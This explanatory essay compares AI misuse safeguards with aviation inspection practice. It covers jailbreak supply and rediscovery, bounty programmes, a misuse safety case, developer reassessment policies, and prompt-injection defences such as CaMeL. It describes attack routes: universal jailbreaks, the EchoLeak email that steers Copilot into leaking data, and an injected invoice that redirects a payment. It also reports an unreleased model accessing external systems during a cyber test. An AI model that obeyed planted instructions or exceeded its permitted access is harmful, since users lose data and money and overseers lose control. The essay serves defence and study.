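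This is reasonable evidence that a supply can shrink, though it shrank slowly, as half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter also had no measure of how hard people were looking, and reports would have fallen in the same way if people had lost interest. A later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, makes that explanation less likely. It extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and concluded that both became more secure with age. It also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors.

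About 61% of OpenBSD's code was unchanged after seven and a half years, so a repair made early in the study still mattered at the end. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models several times in 2.6 years, the time it took to find half of OpenBSD's reported flaws. Old repairs keep helping only if developers carry their attack examples and filters over to the next model. Grok 4.5 did no better than its predecessor in four of FAR.AI's five fields.

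### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Depletion statistics need years of data. Rediscovery is a quicker indicator, because two people searching at random will rarely find the same flaw unless there are few to find. Rediscovery also determines the value of a bug report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) points out that a report is worth more if attackers would probably have exploited the flaw before another well-meaning person reported it.

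Estimates vary of how often a second party finds the same software flaw. The research organisation RAND studied a private collection of exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws unknown to the public, and put the chance of someone else finding the same flaw at about 5.7% a year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that an exploit in the collection lasted 6.9 years on average, but cautions that the collection was small and may not be typical. Another limitation is that RAND counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about rival spies who find the same flaw and keep it secret. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher overall rate of 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. For those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

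AI may be pushing these rates up. In 2026 OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws, independently identified vulnerable patterns matching four of six flaws that the maintainers of dnsmasq, a networking program, later fixed in one release. One program is a tiny sample, but when Anthropic tested other models during the Fable 5 dispute, several found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, which also suggests that AI systems tend to find the same flaws in the same code. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, a defender who runs them first has a much better chance than Brian of finding the attacker's flaw.

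Rescorla added a complication, which is that announcing a flaw helps attackers too. Let p be the chance that an attacker would have rediscovered it, C_priv the harm from secret use before anyone else knows, and C_pub the harm from attacks after the announcement. Disclosure reduces the expected harm only if:

p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret and public attacks do equal harm, p must exceed one half, which is far above every measured rate. C_pub is large for ordinary software because users install patches slowly, and attackers exploit the delay.

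Developers who run their own models can largely avoid this problem. They can change a filter for every customer at once without announcing what it blocks, so C_pub may be close to zero. Rescorla noted that quiet repair would change the balance, although he cited rumours that attackers work out flaws by studying patches. Those attackers had a copy of the patched program, whereas somebody attacking a hosted model can only send it more prompts. If C_pub is that low, even a small chance of rediscovery justifies fixing a jailbreak, as long as the search isn't too expensive and the fix doesn't block much legitimate work.

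### Are jailbreaks more like a million bugs or a thousand?

Jailbreaks seem too numerous to patch if each one is counted separately. The random sample suggests that 1.8% of the 100 million combinations in FAR.AI's toolkit, or about 1.8 million, are universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is more than the number of bugs in Anderson's example.

But all of those combinations use the same 67 techniques, and the 2024 experiment suggests that a filter can learn a technique from very few examples, so the number of separate families may be quite small. The results for the strongest models support this, since none of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers can apparently use up, or nearly use up, the supply of jailbreaks built from well-known methods.

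The UK institute, however, kept finding new methods that the toolkit missed, and no one seems to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks like those for software vulnerabilities. A developer could estimate one from its own bounty reports by counting how often different participants submit the same technique. If most new reports repeated old ones, the supply would probably be running low, at least for people who search as the participants do.

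In the meantime, inspection looks clearly worthwhile against attackers who copy or adapt known methods, and there are probably many such attackers. It offers much less assurance against a skilled team with a method of its own.

### Bounties and the trouble with reporting a jailbreak

Outside testers help because they search differently from a developer's own staff. Peng and colleagues expect bounties and monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to attackers'. Discoverers also need somewhere to send a report, or they may tell no one, like the passenger who noticed the crack in Aloha's fuselage.

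By August 2026, according to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies judged reports against criteria that participants could not see. Anthropic's terms forbade participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. Researchers who were turned down or refused to sign had no safe way to report these jailbreaks directly.

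Other companies offered less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed people to buttons inside its products, which have no place to describe a method. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

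It is sensible to keep a jailbreak secret while a company fixes it, since anyone who read about it could use it. Permanent secrecy is harder to defend because it keeps governments and customers from learning how often safeguards fail. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. A report of a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may reach only the company that runs the bounty, whereas an FAA airworthiness directive reaches every operator of the affected design.

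Companies also have reasons to respond slowly. AI Frontiers suggests that a written record of a reported danger could later help someone sue for negligence. Software companies were slow to respond to reported flaws long before language models. Anderson recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw. The vendor spent that time arguing internally about which department was to blame. He also cites a finding that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time someone reported them.

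After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers proposes the same arrangement for other dangers, with published grading criteria. It also proposes an eventual independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and publish how long repairs take. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, a US centre that has coordinated the repair of software flaws between companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, though developers can still ignore them.

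A clearinghouse would need to judge carefully which reports to pass on. Anderson joked that Brian would report so many bugs that Microsoft would start filtering out his messages. A developer that receives thousands of minor jailbreaks could similarly miss the serious one.

### Models that nobody can repair

Two of the three models in the 2024 experiment, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, have weights that anyone can download and run without a filter. The retrained filter protected these models only because the researchers ran it in front of them. Their developers can release safer versions, but they can't recall or patch the copies people already have.

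For these models, finding a jailbreak after release may do more harm than good. Publishing it helps every attacker who has a copy of the model, and the developer cannot patch those copies. The finding is still useful for the next model.

The developer therefore has to judge before release whether the model's full abilities would be acceptable in anyone's hands, a decision like the one engineers make about safe-life parts. FAR.AI has broken the safeguards of such models within hours, so it is prudent to assume that attackers will have the model with no safeguards at all.

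That judgement is harder than setting a safe life for a landing-gear fitting. Unlike the fitting, which is retired when its calculated life runs out, a downloaded model has no retirement date. Users can also make it more capable by training it further or connecting it to better tools, so a test on release day may understate what it will eventually do. The developer needs a margin for that, but there is no agreed equivalent of the FAA's scatter factor.

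Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could help, if developers can do it precisely enough, because a jailbreak can't easily extract knowledge the model never acquired. A developer can also offer the model only through its own service at first, while it can still fix or withdraw the model, and publish the weights later if what the developer learns is reassuring.

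## A published safety case for misuse safeguards: is there a counterpart to crack growth?

A developer that hosts its own model can repair its safeguards after release, but it has to know how quickly it must act. Aircraft engineers calculate this from crack growth. The closest AI equivalent is in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote it for a hypothetical developer.

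A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds for misuse: a developer can argue that its model is too weak to help with serious harm, or that its safeguards prevent malicious users from getting such help. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model is dangerous without safeguards, so their case rests entirely on the safeguards. Its conclusion is that the expected harm from misuse, measured for instance in deaths per year, stays below a threshold T.

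The safety case covers attacks by a novice who has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on an attempt. It doesn't cover experts or governments.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer begins by measuring how much time the safeguards cost an attacker:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. They keep it from the team that builds the safeguards.
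2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, in any order. Each answer gets a score between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's).
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would cost. It doesn't actually ban the testers, which would slow the search for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
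4. The developer combines the testers' results into a curve, E(r), which gives the total time needed to get around the safeguards for r requests.

FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break a model stop at about this point. Clymer and colleagues go on to ask how much harm the lost time prevents. In their model, the expected harm per year is:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The developer calculates R with the guarded model available and again with no AI model at all. The difference is the harm that the model adds, called the uplift:

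U = R_post − R_none

(The paper's formula for R_none uses the success curve for the unguarded model. This is probably a misprint, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

Safeguards enter the model only as a delay. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model needs r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes E(r) days longer:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

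As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 20 people a year each spend 100 days on an attempt, and that a successful attempt kills 1,000 people on average. Without AI, 0.1% of attempts succeed, so the expected toll is 20 deaths a year. With a model without safeguards, 2% succeed, and the expected toll is 400 deaths a year.

With safeguards, an attacker who makes three requests a day must also spend 60 days on jailbreaking to get 120 requests answered. Those requests would take 40 days on the unguarded model, but take 100 on the guarded one. An attacker who spends 100 days on the guarded model therefore gets only as far as one who spends 40 days on the unguarded model. If such an attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, 100 deaths are expected a year. That is 80 more than the 20 expected without AI, whereas the unguarded model would add 380. If T were 100 added deaths, the developer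 could release the guarded model.

### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year (a) | Expert judgement |
| Harm per success (D) | Expert judgement |
| Time that attackers invest, f(t) | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded model | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
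| Requests per day (Q) | Expert judgement, informed by the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards, E(r) | Red-team measurements, extrapolated; experts adjust for illegal ways around a ban |

Only one of the seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards. A crack-growth calculation is based on laboratory measurements and flight records, but nobody has comparable records of novices trying to cause mass casualties.

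Errors in these inputs multiply. If the experts underestimate both the number of attempts and the harm per success by a factor of three, the true uplift is nine times the estimate. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and argue that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. That seems right for comparing two sets of safeguards, which a developer could do without knowing a or D. In the invented example, the safeguards remove 79% of the uplift whatever the values of a and D, because both cancel out of the ratio. But the decision to release depends on the absolute uplift, which can't be calculated without both values.

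Clymer and colleagues try to compensate for the uncertainty with pessimistic assumptions. Their red-teamers are more skilled than a typical novice, earn large sums for success and own no shares in the developer. They can also start with the easiest requests, whereas an attacker needs answers in a particular order. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that too much pessimism would burden developers needlessly, because evaluations would keep raising false alarms.

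A novice doesn't need a red-teamer's skill if somebody else supplies the jailbreak. The safety case accounts for this by letting the testers search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, with as much money as a novice would have. This should catch techniques that people post or sell openly, but it will probably miss any that circulate only among people who trust each other.

### One month to respond

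After release, the red-teamers keep searching and the developer keeps updating its risk estimate. If the estimate is heading for the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month limit is arbitrary, and they use a simulation to check whether it is short enough. Simulated novices start their attempts at random times, and then a universal jailbreak suddenly removes all protection. With the example settings, the risk passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak.

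This follows the logic of an inspection interval. But the three months start when the jailbreak appears, and the month for responding starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk. That leaves about two months to notice the risk. If a jailbreak stayed secret for ten weeks, the risk could pass the threshold before the developer finished responding, even if the developer responded within the month.

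The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts or when they start, though a well-publicised one could easily attract new attackers. The three months exist only because the simulated attacks are slow. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave these fast threats as an open problem. They suggest that developers rehearse their response before release, which would help with slow threats and perhaps a little with fast ones.

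### What grows if a jailbreak doesn't?

Unlike a crack, a jailbreak doesn't grow with repeated use. It can still become more dangerous if more people learn it, somebody automates it, or the developer puts a more capable model behind the same safeguards.

Any of these changes can happen in a day. Suppose a jailbreak spreads by word of mouth, and the number of people who know it doubles daily. It reaches about a thousand people in ten days, so a developer who notices when 16 people know it has six days to act. If the first person posts it on a popular forum instead, a thousand people may have it by the evening, and nothing the developer could have measured that morning would have predicted the jump.

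Similarly, a difficult technique may be useful only to a few experts until one of them automates it with a program that applies it to any question, after which skill hardly matters. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a procedure that is already automatic or trivial for a person to carry out.

Capability can jump when a developer releases a new model, as it did between Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak that worked on both models would have become much more dangerous on launch day. Developers know when a launch is coming and can test the new model beforehand, but they get no warning before someone posts a jailbreak on a forum.

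Sudden growth violates the condition that damage must be detectable before it becomes critical. A developer often can't detect a jailbreak until someone uses it, and the first use may already do the harm. Scheduled inspections don't help in that case, just as they don't help when an engine fragment cuts through a fuselage.

The attacker's project usually grows gradually. A novice who wants to build a weapon has to obtain materials, make mistakes and come back with more questions, and each question is another chance for the developer's monitoring to catch them. The three months in the simulation come from the length of such projects. This is the safety case's best counterpart to crack growth, although the growth rate is that of the attacker's project, not the flaw.

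That rate also changes from model to model. If a more capable model halved the time for every stage of a project, the three months would shrink to about six weeks. If the response took a month, the developer would have two weeks to notice the jailbreak. A response time that was adequate for one model may therefore be too slow for its successor, even if the safeguards are equally strong.

### Counting the days of exposure

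A developer can still reduce the time that each jailbreak stays open. If N usable jailbreaks appear in a year and each stays open for d days, then:

days of exposure ≤ N × d

Six jailbreaks a year that each stay open for ten days give up to 60 days of exposure. That is 16% of the year, within the 10–20% that Anthropic allowed for in its 2025 safeguards report. Closing each jailbreak in two days reduces the maximum to 12 days. Any overlap between jailbreaks lowers these totals slightly. If they appear at random times, the first falls to about 55 days and the second stays at about 12.

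These totals understate the value of faster repair if an attacker needs access over a long period. A project that requires 40 separate days with a working jailbreak would take eight months at 60 days of exposure a year, and more than three years at 12. But faster repair causes this delay only if the attacker can't collect all the answers in one session. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice benefits from only a few requests a day, which is plausible for laboratory work, where new questions arise as things go wrong. It is less plausible for a project whose questions the attacker can list in advance.

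Neither figure counts jailbreaks the developer never learns about. One that stayed secret for six months would add about 180 days of exposure, nearly four times the 48 days saved by faster repairs. The count should also start when the first attacker can use a jailbreak, but a developer's records normally start when somebody reports it. A developer could therefore cut its average repair time from ten days to two and still leave attackers with a usable jailbreak for most of the year.

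### How often do developers reassess their models?

Many companies have published policies that set out when they will retest a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, collects the relevant passages, along with those from the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so its intervals in the table come from its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

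| Policy | Regular interval | Events that also trigger a reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every 3–6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | None listed | A new frontier model, or a major change in how people can use an existing one |
| Google DeepMind | None listed | First release of a new model, or a material gain in capability |
| Microsoft | At least every 6 months | Completion of the main training stage; deployment |
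| Naver | Every 3 months | A sixfold increase in performance |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report at least every 6 months for a company's most capable models | Reason to believe that the earlier justification no longer holds |

According to METR, California law requires large developers to send the state a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

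None of the passages that METR quotes derives its interval from an estimate of how fast the danger grows. Anthropic's case is the most informative because the company has explained one of its choices. In October 2024, after completing a round of evaluations three days late, it doubled its interval from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That concern is sensible, since a hurried inspection can miss problems, but it is based on the testers' workload. An airline whose inspectors were short of time would need new evidence about the cracks before it could double its inspection interval.

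Anthropic had tried something closer to a growth calculation. Its earlier policy required a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In the same 2024 update, the company admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict a model's capabilities across such a buffer. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

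Triggers based on performance or computing power are closer to aviation practice than calendar-based ones, because airlines schedule many inspections by the number of flights. But these triggers track only the model's capability, and a jailbreak can reach thousands of people without any change to the model. The EU Code's event-based rule would probably cover that situation, since a widely available universal jailbreak would undermine most arguments that a dangerous model is safe, but the rule could take effect only after the developer learned of the jailbreak.

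A six-month report is only part of the inspection, because developers also monitor traffic and run bounties between reports. Under the Air Force's rule of halving the available time, the three months in the simulation would call for a check every six weeks. Developers' written commitments to check between reports are fairly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against standards adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored 10% or less on how often they would evaluate their models. On checking whether safeguards still work, six scored 10% or less and the best score was 43%. These scores measure written promises, so a company that tests constantly but doesn't say so would score badly.

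Some reassessments follow an incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its policy after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cyber test. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

### What safety engineers object to

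Engineers who have spent their careers on safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants are sceptical of the AI versions. Bloomfield and Rushby presented their criticisms at a UK AI Safety Institute conference in November 2024. Clymer and colleagues published six months later and don't reply to them directly, but parts of their paper still work as an answer.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection is that the evidence is weak. They write that red-teaming and similar black-box tests deliver "very low confidence". They see no theory that would let a developer use the time a particular team took to break the safeguards to predict how long future attackers will take.

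Clymer and colleagues address this gap by choosing testers who are better than the attackers. That helps, but they claim only that the testers are more competent on average than an individual novice. Once a model has millions of users, the best of them may well be better than the red team, and one person is enough to publish a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues recognise that more people search for jailbreaks after release, so they want testing to continue. Anthropic is similarly cautious and declines in its current policy to guarantee that its protections will hold against "continually adaptive attackers".

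Bloomfield and Rushby also warn about hazards that nobody has thought of. They say that accidents in modern aircraft systems have come from safety requirements that missed something, not from software that failed to meet its specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers hadn't dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. The equivalent mistake in the misuse case would be a set of harmful requests that left out a route to disaster. Clymer and colleagues list only expert assessment as evidence that the set is complete. They concede that a threat with many routes is hard to represent, and propose testing a harm that is unusually easy to get help with, because if users can't jailbreak the model for that, they probably can't for the rest.

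To counter wishful thinking, Bloomfield and Rushby want every safety case to include "defeaters", explicit doubts that the developer must either refute or accept as remaining risks. An obvious defeater is that attackers may be sharing a jailbreak where the red team can't see it. The developer couldn't refute that, so it would have to accept the risk openly and perhaps add an allowance for it to the exposure count.

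In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers mostly write safety cases just before deployment, and that the researchers' argument is in effect that a model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. In aviation and similar industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft did not crash.

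Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize earlier papers, including a 2024 framework that Clymer also led. The misuse case does better on what happens after release, since it requires continuous testing and a timed response, but it covers little of what comes before. Feakins and colleagues want developers to first try to remove the hazard, for instance by filtering weapons-related material out of the training data, and then control what remains with training, monitoring and identity checks. Clymer and colleagues mention such filtering in an appendix but do not rely on it, partly because they doubt it works when the same knowledge also has legitimate uses.

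British safety regulation requires companies to do more than meet a threshold. They must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If the threshold were the only requirement, a developer that estimated 80 added deaths against a threshold of 100 could stop there. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to keep fixing tractable problems below the threshold, but their safety case doesn't depend on it.

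Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", where people fill in a safety case like a form to justify a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout a project. They also credit the AI papers with rigorous testing methods, and note that some of the authors they criticise have begun to discuss the earlier stages of development.

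It would be easy to meet one of Bloomfield and Rushby's requests, which is that a safety case should state both how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that judgement. In the invented example, each attempt adds 4 deaths on average, so 20 attempts a year give the estimate of 80. If the experts thought that the number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the estimate should be a range from 20 to 320, which includes the threshold of 100. A regulator who saw only the figure of 80 would not know that the decision to release depended on a guess about how many people would try.

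## Agents that read untrusted text: limiting what a deceived model can do

The safety case for misuse depended on guesses about how many people would attack a model and how often they would succeed. Designers of AI agents, which use tools to search email, edit files or make payments, can avoid much of that guesswork by assuming that an attacker will eventually deceive the model and restricting what a deceived model can do. The main threat is prompt injection, where the user is innocent and an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads.

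### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot could read the employee's email and any file the employee could open. It couldn't send email, but the window that displayed its answers could contact outside servers automatically, and those requests could carry data. If the employee later asked an ordinary work question, Copilot might retrieve the attacker's email along with other material, follow instructions hidden in that email and leak confidential information without the employee clicking on anything.

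*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three Microsoft defences that the researchers got past: a classifier to detect prompt injections, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a list of sites that Copilot's window could contact. The list, an ordinary rule with no AI in it, failed because it was too permissive.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025 and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Researchers found a similar weakness that summer in ChatGPT's Deep Research when users connected it to Gmail. In that case, the stolen data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of the theft.

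Microsoft could train its classifier to recognise the researchers' email, but other emails would probably still get through. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a visitor typed as data rather than commands. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote the article, thinks developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

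Tests of filters support him. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated attacker that learned only whether its attempts had worked. One filter, PIGuard, stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% succeeded after the attacker rewrote them, using at most six rounds per target.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops an idea that the blogger Simon Willison proposed two years earlier. One model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a second model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the new system mainly adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and checks each action. CaMeL does not depend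 on recognising malicious text.

1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. From these alone it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program one step at a time and calls the tools.
3. If a step involves making sense of untrusted text, the interpreter sends the text to the reading model. It stores the answer in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
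4. The interpreter tags every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

A value that the program computes from others inherits their tags. If z depends on x and y, then:

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

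The second rule is useful even when nobody is attacking. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes a related system, gives the example of an agent that answers email for a user called Alex. Priya has sent Alex confidential sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has written to ask about sales. A reply based on both emails may be read only by people allowed to read both, and {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own.

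### A redirected payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice that arrived by email. The planning model writes a program with three steps: find the invoice, have the reading model extract the account number and the amount, and send the money. An attacker has tampered with the invoice and hidden instructions in it.

If the instructions tell the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, they have no effect, because the program has no step that forwards email and the reading model can't add one.

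The attacker does better by telling the reading model to report a different account number. Under Willison's original design, the money would go to the attacker, because the plan is still correct and only the value in it has changed. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness. CaMeL tags the account number as coming from an email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable policy, which forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. The interpreter therefore stops the payment, however convincing the invoice was.

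It would also block payment of the genuine invoice, because the plumber's real account number arrived by email too. The interpreter tracks where a value came from but does not check whether it is correct. The user could check the number and approve the payment. Alternatively, the program could take the account number from the user's saved payees and the amount from the user's request, so that nothing in the invoice could affect where the money went.

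### Why the designer doesn't need a list of flaws

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the user's request and other trusted information determine every sequence of actions it could take. If the plan is to email Ann when the meeting is on Monday and Ben otherwise, a false calendar entry can change who gets the email, but it can't make the agent delete a file. The policies also limit the data that each action may use.

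If the interpreter is sound and the policy is right, these limits hold whatever the email contains. Only the first of the four tests from the F-111 case still matters, which is whether anyone can name the places where a flaw would lead to serious harm. For an agent those places are its tools, and there are few of them. An agent in one set of banking tests had eleven. The designer doesn't need a record of past inputs, a rate at which flaws become dangerous or a reliable way to find them. CaMeL resembles fail-safe design in this respect, because it assumes that the model has already failed.

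Enforcing limits in the interpreter also keeps attackers from gaining an advantage by retrying. Willison writes that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. When the interpreter blocks a payment because of where the account number came from, attackers can't get it through by rewording the email, however many times they try.

The guarantee covers only what the agent does, so an attacker can still make the agent say false things. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, whoever wrote the page can influence the summary. If the plan is to email today's schedule to the user's boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the email's text unless a policy prevents it.

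### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can complete 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and whether injected text can make it do something else. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let four attacks through. *AgentSys* (2026) reports similar results for CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed about 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as the undefended agent. Both comparisons come from the makers of rival systems, but Ma and colleagues, who tested CaMeL against their adaptive attacker, also found it the most effective of the ten defences overall and the one that lost the most ordinary tasks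 on four of five models.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the drawbacks of the policies from those of the design. They ran each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times with the policies off and on, and compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori. The table gives their results for GPT-5.2, excluding the attack runs on CaMeL that didn't finish.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
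|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 38% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, policies on | 75% | 430 of 432 |

The percentages are rough because there were so few tasks, but turning on the policies clearly reduced CaMeL's performance a great deal. The policies prevented few additional attacks because the fixed plan had already stopped most of them. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would include. An attacker who knew that the agent used CaMeL would focus on the remaining third, where the policies matter much more.

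The fixed plan itself lowers the agent's success rate, because the planning model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, while an ordinary agent can look at a search result and change course. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss on 112 professional tasks with the policies off. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this loss will probably keep shrinking. The loss from the policies may not, since many of the blocked tasks require the agent to act on information from an untrusted source.

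A perfect benchmark score is weak evidence of security by itself. In tests with several agents working together, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show immunity, because other researchers have used adaptive attacks to break every leading model they tested. The best reason to trust CaMeL is the argument about its design, and the tests mainly check for mistakes in its implementation.

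### Simpler rules with the same aim

CaMeL is one of several ways to apply the same principle. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state a strict version in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

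| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action on the list, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the text of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get a document wrongly accepted |
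| Dual model | The planning model never sees what the reading model extracts | Change an extracted value, such as an address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's wording before the model answers | Plant instructions in the data behind the answer |

Restricting what a deceived model can output can leave little risk. For example, an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files can use a separate model to read each file, with only yes or no allowed as an answer. At worst, that model mistakes a malicious file for an invoice, which an attacker could achieve just as easily by writing a fake invoice.

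Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply because it doesn't require a special interpreter. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

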